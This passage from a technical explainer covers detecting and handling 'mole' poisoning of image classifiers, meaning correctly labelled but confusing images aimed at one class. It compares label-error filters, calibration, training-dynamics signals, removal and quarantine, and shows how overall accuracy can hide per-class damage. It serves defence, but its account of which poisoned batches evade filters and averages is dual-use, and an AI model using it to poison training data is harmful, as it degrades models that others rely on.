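- the images for each pair of classes with the largest gap between P(y=j|x) and P(y=i|x), up to the estimate for that pair;
- only the images that both of the estimate-based rules would remove.

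These rules can disagree about a mole. Suppose the probabilities for the truck in the earlier example, 0.876 for car and 0.118 for truck, are out-of-sample. The first rule removes the truck. If real cars average 0.90 for their own class, the default rule keeps it, because 0.876 is just below that threshold. The pairwise rule would probably remove it, since the gap of 0.758 puts it near the top of the list.

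The default rule sets its highest thresholds for the classes that a network recognises best. Cars are among the easier classes in CIFAR-10, so they would have a high threshold, while cats, which the attacked classifier recognised poorly, would have a much lower one. The rule would therefore readily flag dogs that look like cats, although attacking cats did no harm, but would flag few trucks that look like cars, although the attack on cars did severe damage.

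Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the default rule finds all the wrong labels and no others. The main condition is that every predicted probability falls on the same side of its threshold as an ideal probability, which depends only on the image's true class and so is the same for all trucks. A mole is a truck with a prediction that is very unusual for a truck. If the method flags a mole, the condition has failed and the flag is a false alarm, because the mole's label is correct.

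The false alarms in the published results matter to a defender looking for moles, because moles are correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels deliberately made wrong, the default rule found 86–88% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the images it flagged were correctly labelled. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the researchers inspected 500 images flagged by the pairwise rule and found a problem with 58% of them, such as a wrong label, several objects in one picture or two classes that overlap. The other 42% had nothing wrong with them, but the network still assigned them to another class, which comes close to the definition of a mole. Nobody has trained a network on a concentrated batch of these images to see whether they do damage.

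The default rule can also miss many bad labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares confident learning with a full label review of 40,000 document pages. The review found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages, while confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on which of eleven models scored the pages. With default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the bad labels. Flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label found 24–38% of them, and 38–53% of those flags were correct. A defender who would rather discard some good images than miss moles should probably start with this simpler rule.

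### Margins during training

A single score taken at one moment can be noisy. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, instead follow each image through training. On each pass through the data, they take the score for the image's own label, before softmax, and subtract the highest score for any other class. The average of this margin over all *T* passes is the area under the margin, or AUM:

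AUM(x) = (1/T) Σₜ [z_label(x) − max z_other(x)]

The example truck scores 1 for truck and 3 for car, so its margin at that moment is −2. If a car has the label "truck", training on that image raises its truck score, while training on the correctly labelled cars raises its car score. The margin stays low or negative until the network memorises the image.

To decide how low an AUM is suspicious, Pleiss and colleagues assign some of the images to a made-up class. On CIFAR-10, this eleventh class gets one image in eleven. The network can learn these labels only by memorising them, so the images behave like label errors. The filter removes every image with its original label whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the made-up class. A second run relabels a different set of images, so that the filter can check the ones relabelled in the first. Both runs stop about halfway through normal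 training, before the network has memorised much, so together they add about as much compute as one full training run.

On the unaltered CIFAR-10, this removed 3% of the images, and the test error went from 8.1% to 7.9%. It is unknown whether the strongest moles were among that 3%, but the design works against finding them, because AUM is meant to remove wrongly labelled images and keep correctly labelled ones that are hard to learn. A mole that the network still gets wrong late in training, like the example truck, would have a low AUM. But suppose a truck ends training with a probability of 0.75 for truck and 0.21 for car. Its margin is then ln(0.75/0.21), or about +1.3, like that of any other image that is slow to learn. The cutoff is likely to be too low to catch it, because thousands of other trucks help the network learn its label, while no other images help it learn the label of the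 made-up class.

Newer methods may be worse at finding moles because they are better at finding mislabelled images. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, measure how uncertain a network is about an image on each training pass. They count the uncertainty as positive when the predicted class matches the label and negative when it doesn't, then add up the results. An image that is hard but correctly labelled tends to start out negative and turn positive as the network learns it, while a mislabelled image stays negative. On CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 with real human labelling mistakes, their method had an F1 score (a combined measure of how many errors a method finds and how many of its flags are right) of 81.4%, compared with 74.5% for AUM and 67.6% for confident learning. A method improves this score by not flagging hard, correctly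 labelled images, which include moles.

One practical advantage of AUM in the offline attack is that a defender who recorded the scores during normal training already has a margin history for every mole before the poison batch arrives. AUM is less reliable in continual learning because it relies on training with real cars to keep the margin of a car-like truck low. If the learner has kept no cars, that margin would rise quickly and the truck's AUM would look normal.

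### Calibration

A defender who filters with one cutoff for every class assumes that a probability of 0.5 means the same thing for cars as for cats. This is true only if the scorer is calibrated, meaning that about half of the images given a probability of 0.5 for a class belong to that class. Neural networks often aren't calibrated, but the defender can correct this after training by using separate labelled examples to fit a curve that converts the network's probabilities into observed frequencies.

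Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested this correction with four detectors, including AUM and a version of confident learning. In their example, one class has 90 points and the other has 10, with five wrong labels in each. Without calibration, the ten points that AUM ranked as most suspect were all in the small class, because the model was underconfident about that class. After calibration, the suspect points came from both classes. The same pattern held across 19 datasets, and models trained on the filtered data had a significantly lower test loss. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the gains levelled off after about a hundred. Calibrating on data with wrong labels helped less but did no significant harm.

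All 19 datasets were text or tables, and the models were linear, so the benefit for image networks is a reasonable guess. The argument for a benefit is strongest in continual learning, where a model tends to favour the classes it learned most recently. The attacked classes are older, so the model may consistently give them probabilities that are too low, making new images that resemble an old class look less suspicious than they should.

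Even a perfectly calibrated classifier has moles. Of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.876 for car, about one in eight is something else. Rescaling the probabilities for a class also leaves the images in much the same order, so it changes where a sensible cutoff lies but has little effect on which trucks get the highest car probabilities.

### The choice of scorer

A large enough network can learn every label in its training set, even if the labels are random. Once it has learned that a particular mole is a truck, the image's off-class probability falls and can no longer be used to detect it. Out-of-sample scoring avoids this, provided that the scorer hasn't learned to recognise such images from other moles. If a defender ran four-way cross-validation on the poison batch alone, each network would train on 75 moles and no other trucks. It would learn that car-like trucks are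 trucks, and then give the remaining 25 low off-class probabilities. In a pool that also held the other 4,900 trucks, those 75 images would have much less effect on what the network learned.

A model that keeps training has the same weakness. Training on moles makes it better at calling such images trucks and worse at recognising cars. If it then scores the next batch, it will miss more of the moles. A defender should score new images before training on them, using a copy of the model saved before any suspect data arrived.

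Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much the scorer's training matters, though with wrong labels instead of moles. Their attack plants a backdoor by changing 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and no images. They ran the same nearest-neighbour check on features from several networks and reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a random poison looks more suspicious than a random clean image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For an attack on dogs and cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.995 with features from the same kind of network trained on correct labels. With DINOv2, a public network trained on images without labels, it scored 0.967. Computing the DINOv2 features for all 50,000 images took about 8% as long as training the classifier.

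Good features alone didn't stop the attack. When Dey and Islam ran confident learning on the DINOv2 features and removed the 2,728 most suspicious images, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time. Removing the same number with a rule that compares each image with the class centres cut this to 26%.

In continual learning, a saved copy of the model can't serve as the scorer when the confounding class is new. A copy saved before the first trucks arrived has no output for trucks, so it must assign every truck to an older class, often cars. CLIP, the attackers' own scorer in continual learning, avoids this problem because it accepts any list of class names. It compares the image's features with the features of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. An adjustable setting called the temperature controls how extreme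 those probabilities are, so a cutoff that works for one scorer won't necessarily work for another.

If the attacker used CLIP with the same class names, the defender could reproduce the attacker's ranking almost exactly. If the attacker used a different scorer, it is unknown how much the rankings would overlap. The best clue is from Pleiss and colleagues, who compared rankings from ResNets and DenseNets (another family of convolutional networks) on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. AUM rankings had a correlation of over 0.98 between any two networks, while rankings by loss on held-out images had a correlation of only about 0.40. This favours averaging over the course of training, but much of the agreement on AUM may have been about which labels were wrong, and the mole experiments had no planted label errors.

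An independent scorer also raises a problem that doesn't exist for label errors. Any accurate model should detect a picture of a car labelled "truck". But a mole labelled "truck" really is a truck, so a more accurate scorer is more likely to classify it as one and fail to flag it. The ideal scorer for finding moles would therefore make the same mistakes as the model it protects.

A count by Dey and Islam suggests roughly how many moles a strong independent model would find. For each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, they used DINOv2 features and the correct labels to count the images of one class that have at least half of their nearest neighbours in the other. They wanted to know how many labels an attacker could change without being detected by a neighbour check, but such a check would also flag these images under their true labels. They found 265 dogs among the cats, 83 trucks among the cars,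 82 cats among the dogs and 72 cars among the trucks. No other pair had more than 43, and 29 of the 90 pairs had none.

DINOv2 classifies CIFAR-10 with 96% accuracy by nearest neighbours, but it still finds roughly 80 candidates for each of the two most damaging attacks, trucks against cars and cats against dogs. It is unknown whether these are the same images that a ResNet-18 would pick as its 100 strongest moles. The largest count, 265, is for dogs among cats, which is the harmless direction. Dey and Islam also warn that DINOv2 was trained on many pictures like those in CIFAR-10 and may do worse on satellite or medical images.

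### Confidence and damage

A defender who has the attacker's own scorer still has to choose a cutoff. The table shows seven pairs of classes for which Wisdom and colleagues report both the scores and the damage, using ResNet-18. The third column of figures is not available to a filter.

| Attacked class | Moles from | 99th percentile of off-class probability | Images above it | Change in accuracy with 100 moles (points) |
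|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat | 0.99 | 50 | −51.6 |
| Deer | Bird | 0.52 | 50 | +4.1 |
| Car | Truck | 0.21 | 50 | −50.4 |
| Plane | Ship | 0.21 | 50 | −11.5 |
| Coat | Shirt | 0.93 | 60 | −29.3 |
| Ankle boot | Sneaker | 0.81 | 60 | −12.7 |
| Dress | Top | 0.71 | 60 | −15.3 |

The first four pairs are from CIFAR-10, where 1% of a class is 50 images, so 50 cats score at least 0.99 as dogs. The paper's appendix also gives a 97th percentile of about 0.81, apparently for the same pair, which would put 150 cats above that level. Removing every cat that scores over 0.8 as a dog would eliminate all 100 moles and only about 50 other cats.

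The same filter would do badly on trucks. Only 50 trucks score above 0.21 as cars, so about half of the 100 truck moles score below that, and a cutoff of 0.8 would miss those and probably many more. These moles lowered accuracy on cars by 50.4 points, almost as much as the cat moles lowered it on dogs. At least 50 birds score 0.52 or more as deer, so a cutoff of 0.5 would remove more birds than trucks, even though 100 bird moles did not lower accuracy on deer at all. Ships and trucks have the same 99th percentile, but the truck moles lowered accuracy more than four times as much as the ship moles did.

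Wisdom and colleagues describe off-class probability and damage as loosely correlated. That fits the earlier sketch of a gradient step, where off-class probability measures the mole's error but not how closely its features resemble a real car's. The damage must also depend on how many cars lie close enough to the boundary to cross it, which no score for a truck can measure. Deer may be further from the boundary with birds.

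The continual-learning results suggest the same. Wisdom and colleagues first attacked only through pairs whose moles they expected to average over 0.5 in off-class probability. The replay method DER then had a median loss of 12.8% across 27 attacked CIFAR-100 classes. When they lowered the threshold to 0.01, the number of attacked classes rose to 45 and the median loss was still 12.2%. If the low-scoring pairs had been harmless, the median should have dropped further, although some of the loss may have come from the extra pass of training.

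A filter that misses half the moles might still weaken the attack. The 50 trucks that scored above 0.21 have larger errors on the car class than the 50 below, so removing them would take away at least half of the total push against cars. The published results don't show which half caused the harm. In a combined attack on four pairs with 200 moles each, at least 150 of the truck moles scored below 0.21 and cars lost 50.9 points, but the top 50 were still in the batch. An experiment could test this by leaving out those 50 and attacking with the next 100.

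A defender could also give each pair of classes its own cutoff. For trucks that look like cars, the cutoff could be the car score that 2% of trusted trucks exceed. Flagging every truck above it would catch all 100 of the strongest moles, however low their scores, as long as the attacker used the same scorer. Doing this for every pair could flag up to 18% of the clean images, since each class has nine others to be confused with. But the attack did serious damage on only a handful of the 90 CIFAR-10 pairs. A defender could find the vulnerable pairs by running the attack on a copy of the model, which takes two gradient steps per pair. Protecting five of them would flag about 1% of the data.

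All of these percentiles come from a classifier scoring the images it was trained on, and out-of-sample scores could be quite different. The cats at 0.99 show that the classifier hadn't memorised everything, but it may well have memorised many of the trucks. A truck that scores 0.2 here might score 0.9 with a network that wasn't trained on it, and confident learning would then have a good chance of catching it. Cross-validation on CIFAR-10 took Northcutt and colleagues about an hour, so this would be quick to check, but nobody appears to have published the result.

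## Can a correctly labelled mole be told from a label error, and should it be removed?

When a filter flags an image labelled "truck" because a classifier takes it for a car, the usual next step is label review, in which a person checks the label against the picture. Telling a label error from a mole is mostly easy at this point, because the label error shows a car and the mole shows a truck that looks like a car. But reviewers put correctly labelled images back in the training set, so label review does nothing to stop a mole attack.

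### What a reviewer finds

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counted the wrong labels among images that classifiers get wrong. The main test used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which annotators have since relabelled from scratch by drawing a box around every noticeable object. Guo counted an original label as wrong if no box held an object of that class. There were 1,892 images that all 66 supervised classifiers in the test got wrong. Leaving out the few where the annotators were unsure, 61% of these had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could be marked wrong for predicting a different one. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

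The share of wrong labels depends heavily on the dataset and on how many classifiers have to fail. Guo took the most common of about 50 human votes as the true class of each CIFAR-10 test image. The linear probes in the table are simple classifiers trained on another network's features.

| Images | Number | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, whole validation set | 50,000 | 11.1% |
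| ImageNet, missed by one ResNet-50 | about a quarter of the set | 28% |
| ImageNet, missed by all 66 classifiers | 1,892 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, whole test set | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, missed by one classifier with 92–94.5% accuracy | about 550–800 | 5.0–6.5% |
| CIFAR-10, missed under the strictest tests with linear probes | 13–36 | about half |

On CIFAR-10, one of the three datasets in the offline mole experiment, a reviewer would find few label errors among the flagged images. Suppose a defender gets out-of-sample predictions for all 50,000 training images from a classifier with 93% accuracy and flags the 3,500 it gets wrong. If the training labels are about as reliable as the test labels, roughly 200 of the flagged images are mislabelled. The reviewer would approve the other 3,300, and an attacker's 100 moles would make up 3% of them.

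A defender could shorten the list by flagging only the images that several classifiers misclassify. This finds label errors more efficiently but makes moles harder to find, because a truck that only the victim model misclassifies as a car is no longer flagged.

Some moles may be label errors, because the offline experiment used CIFAR-10's labels without checking them. If 0.8% of them are wrong, about 40 of the 5,000 images labelled "truck" aren't trucks, and any that are really cars would rank near the top of the attacker's list. A reviewer would be right to remove those. Nobody appears to have reported how many of the 100 strongest moles are mislabelled, although a person could check them in a few minutes.

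Reviewers also make mistakes, mostly by accepting labels they should reject. Guo tested a volunteer on 30 images with known answers. The volunteer never rejected a correct label but accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones. Guo also used two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only when both flagged it. On images that classifiers had misclassified, the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels they flagged were wrong. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified and that people then checked by hand, the pair caught only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found.

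Excluding unclear cases, the volunteer judged 10% of the ImageNet-A labels to be wrong, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. ImageNet-A therefore consists mostly of correctly labelled photographs that a standard network misclassifies, so it is close to a ready-made supply of moles. Careful review can also find such images in ordinary data. Guo took the ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified and kept the 444 that two separate relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. Another 36 classifiers, not used in the selection, got 44% of these right on average, compared with 79% of all validation images.

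The review process could therefore do harm if a team collects the flagged images that reviewers have approved and trains on them together, because this creates a batch of confusing, correctly labelled images without any attacker. Those images would involve many pairs of classes, so they should do less damage than a batch aimed at one pair, but returning them to training a few at a time would be safer.

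### Signs of difficulty during training

Reviewing thousands of images is expensive, so researchers have looked for patterns in training that distinguish hard images from mislabelled ones. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability *p* that a network gives to an example's own label on each of *E* passes through the data. They call the average "confidence" and the standard deviation "variability":

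confidence = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

variability = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − confidence)²]

Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, while ambiguous ones have high variability. Hard-to-learn examples are low in both, and many are mislabelled. Swayamdipta and colleagues worked with text rather than images. A detector that used only confidence flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles, and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones.

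A mole could fall into either of the difficult groups. If a network gives the car-like truck a probability of 0.118 for "truck" on every pass, the truck has a confidence of 0.118 and no variability, like a mislabelled car. If the probability swings between 0.1 and 0.9, the truck counts as ambiguous.

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) splits the training data into two halves. A network trains on the first half until it predicts the given label of every image in it, then continues training on the second half alone. The forgetting time of a first-half image is the pass after which the network never again predicts that image's given label. The network soon forgets a mislabelled car, because the second half contains many similar cars with the correct label. It takes longer to forget a rare but correctly labelled image, because little in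 the second half resembles it.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels made wrong, forgetting time detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.740 for the time a network took to learn an image. The running total of confidence during ordinary training, which ranks images in the same way as the *Dataset Cartography* measure, did slightly better than forgetting time, at 0.947. The more elaborate forgetting-time method is therefore hard to justify for detection alone.

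When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from aeroplanes, the images it forgot earliest included correctly labelled horses against the sky and planes on green backgrounds, because the network had relied on the background. A mole, such as a truck whose features resemble a car's, should also be forgotten early, since training on the cars in the second half of the data would lead the network to classify it as a car. Forgetting time would then flag both moles and label errors, and a label check could separate them. A continual learner may be unable to use this method, because the second half must contain fresh images of the attacked class.

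The signed-uncertainty method of Li and colleagues is the most direct attempt to tell hard images from mislabelled ones. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, and makes it negative on any pass where the network's prediction differs from the label. In a test on skin-lesion images, they switched 10% of the labels, favouring classes that a network tended to confuse. Adding the sign raised the F1 score from 35% to 48%.

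The example truck contributes −0.40 on a pass where the network gives "car" a probability of 0.876. If the network later gives "truck" 0.75 and "car" 0.21, the truck contributes +0.67 per pass, and the total soon becomes positive. The method would then correctly treat the truck's label as right, but that doesn't help find moles. The formula could also make an extreme mole look less suspicious than a moderate one, because entropy is low when the network is nearly certain, even if it is wrong. For example, a cat that scores 0.99 as a dog contributes only about −0.06.

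None of these methods distinguishes a mole from an ordinary hard image. No test of a single image's difficulty could, because moles are ordinary hard images whose harm depends on the other images that arrive with them. A defender can learn, at most, which class the network confuses a single image with.

### What removal would cost

Wisdom and colleagues doubt that a defender should always remove moles. They argue that edge cases can make a classifier more robust, so the defender faces a dilemma over whether to accept an image that is valid and unaltered but confusing. In their offline experiments, accuracy on the confounding class generally rose after the attack. They suggest that training on images of trucks the network was unsure about made it better at handling unusual trucks.

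A simpler explanation for the rise is that the boundary moved towards the cars. The classifier then labels more pictures as trucks, so it gets more real trucks right even if it has learned nothing useful about them. In the combined attack, any gain on cats came with over 600 more dogs labelled as cats. The result therefore doesn't show that moles are valuable in normal training.

Better evidence comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They measure how far a network has to memorise an image *x* to get it right:

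memorisation(x) = P(correct on x, trained with x) − P(correct on x, trained without x)

If a network classifies a picture of a truck as a car unless it has trained on that picture, the picture has a memorization value near 1. Many moles found with out-of-sample scores would also have high values. Feldman and Zhang estimated these values by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had values of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6.

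Feldman and Zhang also looked for single training images that made a large difference to accuracy on a particular test image. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs. Removing the training images in those pairs, at most 2% of the data, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. The effect is large for so few images, but it overstates how much a mole filter would lower accuracy, because they selected the training images for their benefit to that same test set. The most influential pairs were also mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

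The ImageNet result gives a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost by removing images. If the loss were proportional to the number of images removed, removing 1% of the data would lower accuracy by about 0.1 points, and removing 18% would lower it by about 2 points. A filter would flag roughly these shares of CIFAR-10 if it protected five vulnerable pairs of classes or all 90, respectively. Protecting only the vulnerable pairs therefore seems to reduce overall accuracy only slightly, although the loss would fall on a few classes.

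Memorised images can be valuable because real data contain many rare types of object. A training set might have only one photograph of a certain kind of truck, and a network that doesn't learn it will misclassify similar trucks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. In Feldman and Zhang's theory, useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and wrong labels, so a filter can't reliably separate them.

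Maini and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 without added label errors, removing the images that the network forgot soonest hurt accuracy less than removing images at random. Removing the images that it learned most slowly hurt accuracy more. This suggests that a defender may lose little accuracy by removing moles if most of them are images with misleading backgrounds, but will lose more if most are rare kinds of truck. Nobody appears to have measured which kind is more common among moles.

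Research on data pruning, which removes training images to save computing time, also shows that the value of hard images depends on the rest of the data. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) removed about 40% of their CIFAR-10 training images, starting with the easiest, with almost no loss of accuracy. When many labels were wrong, the same order severely hurt accuracy because it kept the label errors until last. Starting with the hardest images instead improved accuracy at first. A defender with clean data who removes moles is discarding the kind of hard images that pruning would normally keep.

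Text experiments show the same pattern that Paul and colleagues found in images, where difficult examples helped until they made up nearly all of the training data. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, its accuracy on a separate test set was 87.6%, compared with 86.0% for training on everything. But when they used only the most ambiguous 17%, the model did no better than chance. Training worked again once they replaced a tenth of that smaller set with easy examples.

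### The imbalance that removal creates

Removing moles takes images from one side of one class. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) use a simple model in *DRoP* to show how class sizes affect the boundary between classes. Two classes lie along a line, with averages at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. When the classes are the same size, the boundary that gives the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. When the narrow class has half as many examples as the wide one, this boundary moves towards the narrow class and misclassifies 9.1% of each.

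The effect of removing examples depends on where they lie as well as how many are removed. In the same model, removing examples close to the class averages left the boundary almost unchanged, even though it made the classes unequal in size. Moles lie far from their class average. Removing the 100 strongest from 5,000 trucks shrinks the class by only 2%, but those trucks do the most to keep the boundary away from their own class, so the classifier will probably label more unusual trucks as cars. A defender can restore the class size by adding ordinary trucks, but these won't replace the information the unusual ones provided.

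The problem is worse inside the poison batch, where the moles are the only truck images. If a filter removes all 100 moles, the remaining 900 images contain no trucks, and each one slightly lowers the truck score during training. The defender needs to add ordinary truck images or drop the whole batch.

Removal may also affect some classes more than others. *UNSEEN* (2025), which scores images to decide which to keep, found that scoring them with models that hadn't trained on them gave higher priority to images from the hardest class. A mole filter that uses similar scores to decide what to remove would probably take most from the classes that are already weakest. Overall accuracy can hide this. In Vysogorets and colleagues' tests, one pruning method had some of the best overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 but removed entire classes when it kept only 10% of the data. Milder pruning is much safer.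 *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) reports that a network trained on the 80% of ImageNet left after pruning had nearly the same accuracy on each class as one trained on everything, with a very small loss on the weakest classes.

### Down-weighting, delay and quarantine

A defender can also keep a flagged image but limit its influence. Nobody appears to have tested these options on moles, but the earlier arithmetic roughly suggests how they would work.

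Down-weighting multiplies the image's loss by a number below 1, which shrinks its gradient by the same factor. In the earlier example, 100 moles had a combined error of 88 on the car score, against 2 for the 100 ordinary cars. Halving the moles' weight would reduce their 88 only to 44. Matching the cars' 2 would require a weight of about 0.02, at which point the network would learn almost nothing from the moles. Down-weighting makes more sense when the defender is unsure about many images and the poison is less concentrated. It also reduces the truck class's total influence, so it causes a milder version of the imbalance that removal causes.

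Delaying the flagged trucks preserves more of their value. The defender stores them and releases them gradually among ordinary trucks and cars. The 100 strongest moles make up 2% of CIFAR-10's trucks, so a natural rate would be two per hundred trucks. Releasing them all would then take 5,000 trucks in total and a similar number of cars. This is easy when the full dataset is available, but a continual learner may not have enough old images. In the mole experiments, the methods with replay stored 2,000 images, or only 20 per class once they had learned 100 classes. Wisdom and colleagues also note that privacy rules may forbid storing images at all.

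Quarantine holds flagged images back until a further check clears them. The defender can review labels meanwhile, but a correct label isn't enough to release an image. The defender must also check how many similar images arrived together and how training on them affects the attacked class. Quarantine takes the most time and storage, and it can keep out data that the classifier badly needs. If a manufacturer launches a truck that looks like a car, the first photographs of it will arrive together, have correct labels and be misclassified, just like a batch of moles. Deleting them would leave the classifier unable to recognise the new truck, but a defender who has quarantined them can still add them once there are enough images of ordinary trucks and cars to train alongside them.

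## What does class balance hide, and what does it leave visible?

A mole attack and a new model of truck can both produce a batch of genuine, confusing images, so a defender has to look at the batch as a whole. The easiest check is to count the images in each class, but class-balanced poisoning is designed to pass it. When the attacker uses cats to attack dogs in CIFAR-10, the batch holds 100 images from each of the ten classes, and the only unusual thing is which cat images were chosen.

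### Class shares and class contents

The probability of drawing an image *x* with label *y* from a dataset splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The first factor, p(y), is the share of the data with label *y*. The second, p(x|y), describes which images turn up within that class. If *q* stands for the same quantities in the poison batch, then

q(y) = p(y) for every class

q(x|y) = p(x|y) for every class except *c*

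q(x|y=c) ≠ p(x|y=c)

The confounding class changes drastically. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, and the attacker uses only the strongest 100. Those images make up 2% of the cats in the training set but all of the cats in the batch.

Most checks on class balance look for label shift, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) define in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* as a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. Their example is a pneumonia outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but its effect on a chest X-ray doesn't change. In the reverse case, which *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) calls conditional shift, p(y) stays fixed and p(x|y) changes. A class-balanced mole batch is a conditional shift in a single class.

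Any check that uses only the labels will therefore miss it. The class counts are normal, and so is the result of any statistical test on them. Reweighting the classes does nothing because they are already balanced. A quota of 100 images per class lets in all 100 moles. Quotas could even help an attacker who can supply only cats, if the defender's software fills the rest of the batch with ordinary images of the other nine classes.

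Lipton and colleagues' own test is harder to evade, because it compares a classifier's predicted classes and doesn't need labels for the new data. They prove that, if p(x|y) hasn't changed, the predicted shares change exactly when the true shares do. The proof also requires that the training data include every class and that the classifier's pattern of mistakes doesn't make any classes impossible to tell apart. A mole batch does change p(x|y), so the proof doesn't apply, but the test might still raise an alarm. The 100 strongest cat moles probably all score above 0.8 as dogs, so the classifier would find about 200 dogs in the batch and almost no cats. The test would wrongly indicate that the share of dogs had doubled, and a defender who then checked the labels would see the contradiction.

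The same test would be much weaker against truck moles. At least half of them score below 0.21 as cars, so the classifier probably still recognises most of them as trucks, and the predicted counts would change little. To detect the attack, the defender would need the whole distribution of car scores among the batch's trucks. Class balance doesn't hide that distribution, and a test on the whole batch can use it.

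### The average and the attacked class

Class balance doesn't hide the damage either, but the usual way of reporting accuracy can. With *K* classes of equal size, a classifier's total accuracy is the average of its accuracies on the separate classes, so

change in total = (sum of the changes in all K classes) / K

In the dog-and-cat attack, accuracy on dogs fell by 51.6 points. If accuracy on the other nine classes had stayed the same, total accuracy would have fallen by 51.6 / 10, or about 5.2 points. Wisdom and colleagues measured a fall of only 3.1 points. The changes across all ten classes must therefore add up to about −31 points, so the other nine classes gained about 20.6 points between them.

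CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 pictures of each class, so this means 516 more mistakes on dogs and about 206 fewer on the other classes combined. Most of the gain probably went to cats, since Wisdom and colleagues found little change in the classes that were neither attacked nor confounding. If cats gained all of it, their accuracy rose from about 60% to about 80%, which partly hides the loss on dogs.

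The table gives the same calculation for all seven pairs with published totals, using ResNet-18 and 100 moles. The last column is ten times the change in total accuracy minus the change in the attacked class. Since the totals are rounded, it could be off by about half a point.

| Attacked class | Moles from | Change in attacked class | Expected change in total if no other class changed | Measured change in total | Combined change in the other nine classes |
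|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Cat | −51.6 | −5.2 | −3.1 | +20.6 |
| Car | Truck | −50.4 | −5.0 | −5.1 | −0.6 |
| Plane | Ship | −11.5 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +8.5 |
| Deer | Bird | +4.1 | +0.4 | −1.0 | −14.1 |
| Coat | Shirt | −29.3 | −2.9 | −2.2 | +7.3 |
| Ankle boot | Sneaker | −12.7 | −1.3 | −0.9 | +3.7 |
| Dress | Top | −15.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 | +4.3 |

In the attack on cars, almost no gain offset the loss, perhaps because the classifier already recognised trucks well and had little room to improve. The attack on planes barely changed the total. The attack on deer had the oddest result. It failed on its intended class, yet the other nine classes lost about 14 points combined. A defender who guessed that deer were the target and checked only deer would have missed this loss.

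An attack that does more damage is easier to notice. When Wisdom and colleagues attacked dogs, deer, cars and planes together, total accuracy fell by 14 points, a drop few people would overlook. The whole drop came from the four attacked classes, while combined accuracy on the other classes rose slightly.

### More classes, smaller averages

A loss of accuracy in one class affects the average less when there are more classes. A fall of 51.6 points in one class lowers the average by about 0.5 points with 100 classes and 0.05 points with 1,000, if accuracy in the other classes stays the same. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, so this fall would mean about 26 more mistakes in 50,000 pictures. For a classifier with 79% accuracy, chance differences in which 50,000 pictures were chosen for the test would move the result by about 0.2 points, four times as much.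 Testing the old and new models on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise, but a difference of 0.05 points would still be unlikely to worry anyone.

Nobody appears to have measured a single-class mole attack on a 1,000-class model, so this is only arithmetic, and it assumes the attack works as well there as on CIFAR-10. The continual-learning experiments had 100 classes, but each attacked many of them at once. On CIFAR-100, the learner LwM lost 48.6% of its accuracy on the median attacked class, while the average relative loss over all classes was 4.5%. On ImageNet-Subset, LwM's attacked classes lost 18.6% and average accuracy over all classes rose by 2.9%, but both results varied so much between trials that the rise may be chance. The loss was diluted much less for DER on ImageNet-Subset, where the attacked classes lost 21% and the overall loss was 10.2%, because the attack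 covered 42 of the 100 classes.

With a continual learner, a defender may also mistake the damage from moles for ordinary forgetting. Per-class accuracy is a far better signal than overall accuracy, because a class that loses half its accuracy shows the same loss whether there are ten classes or 1,000. Wisdom and colleagues warn that an attack like theirs could go unnoticed by users who look only at overall accuracy.

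### Balance as an experimental control

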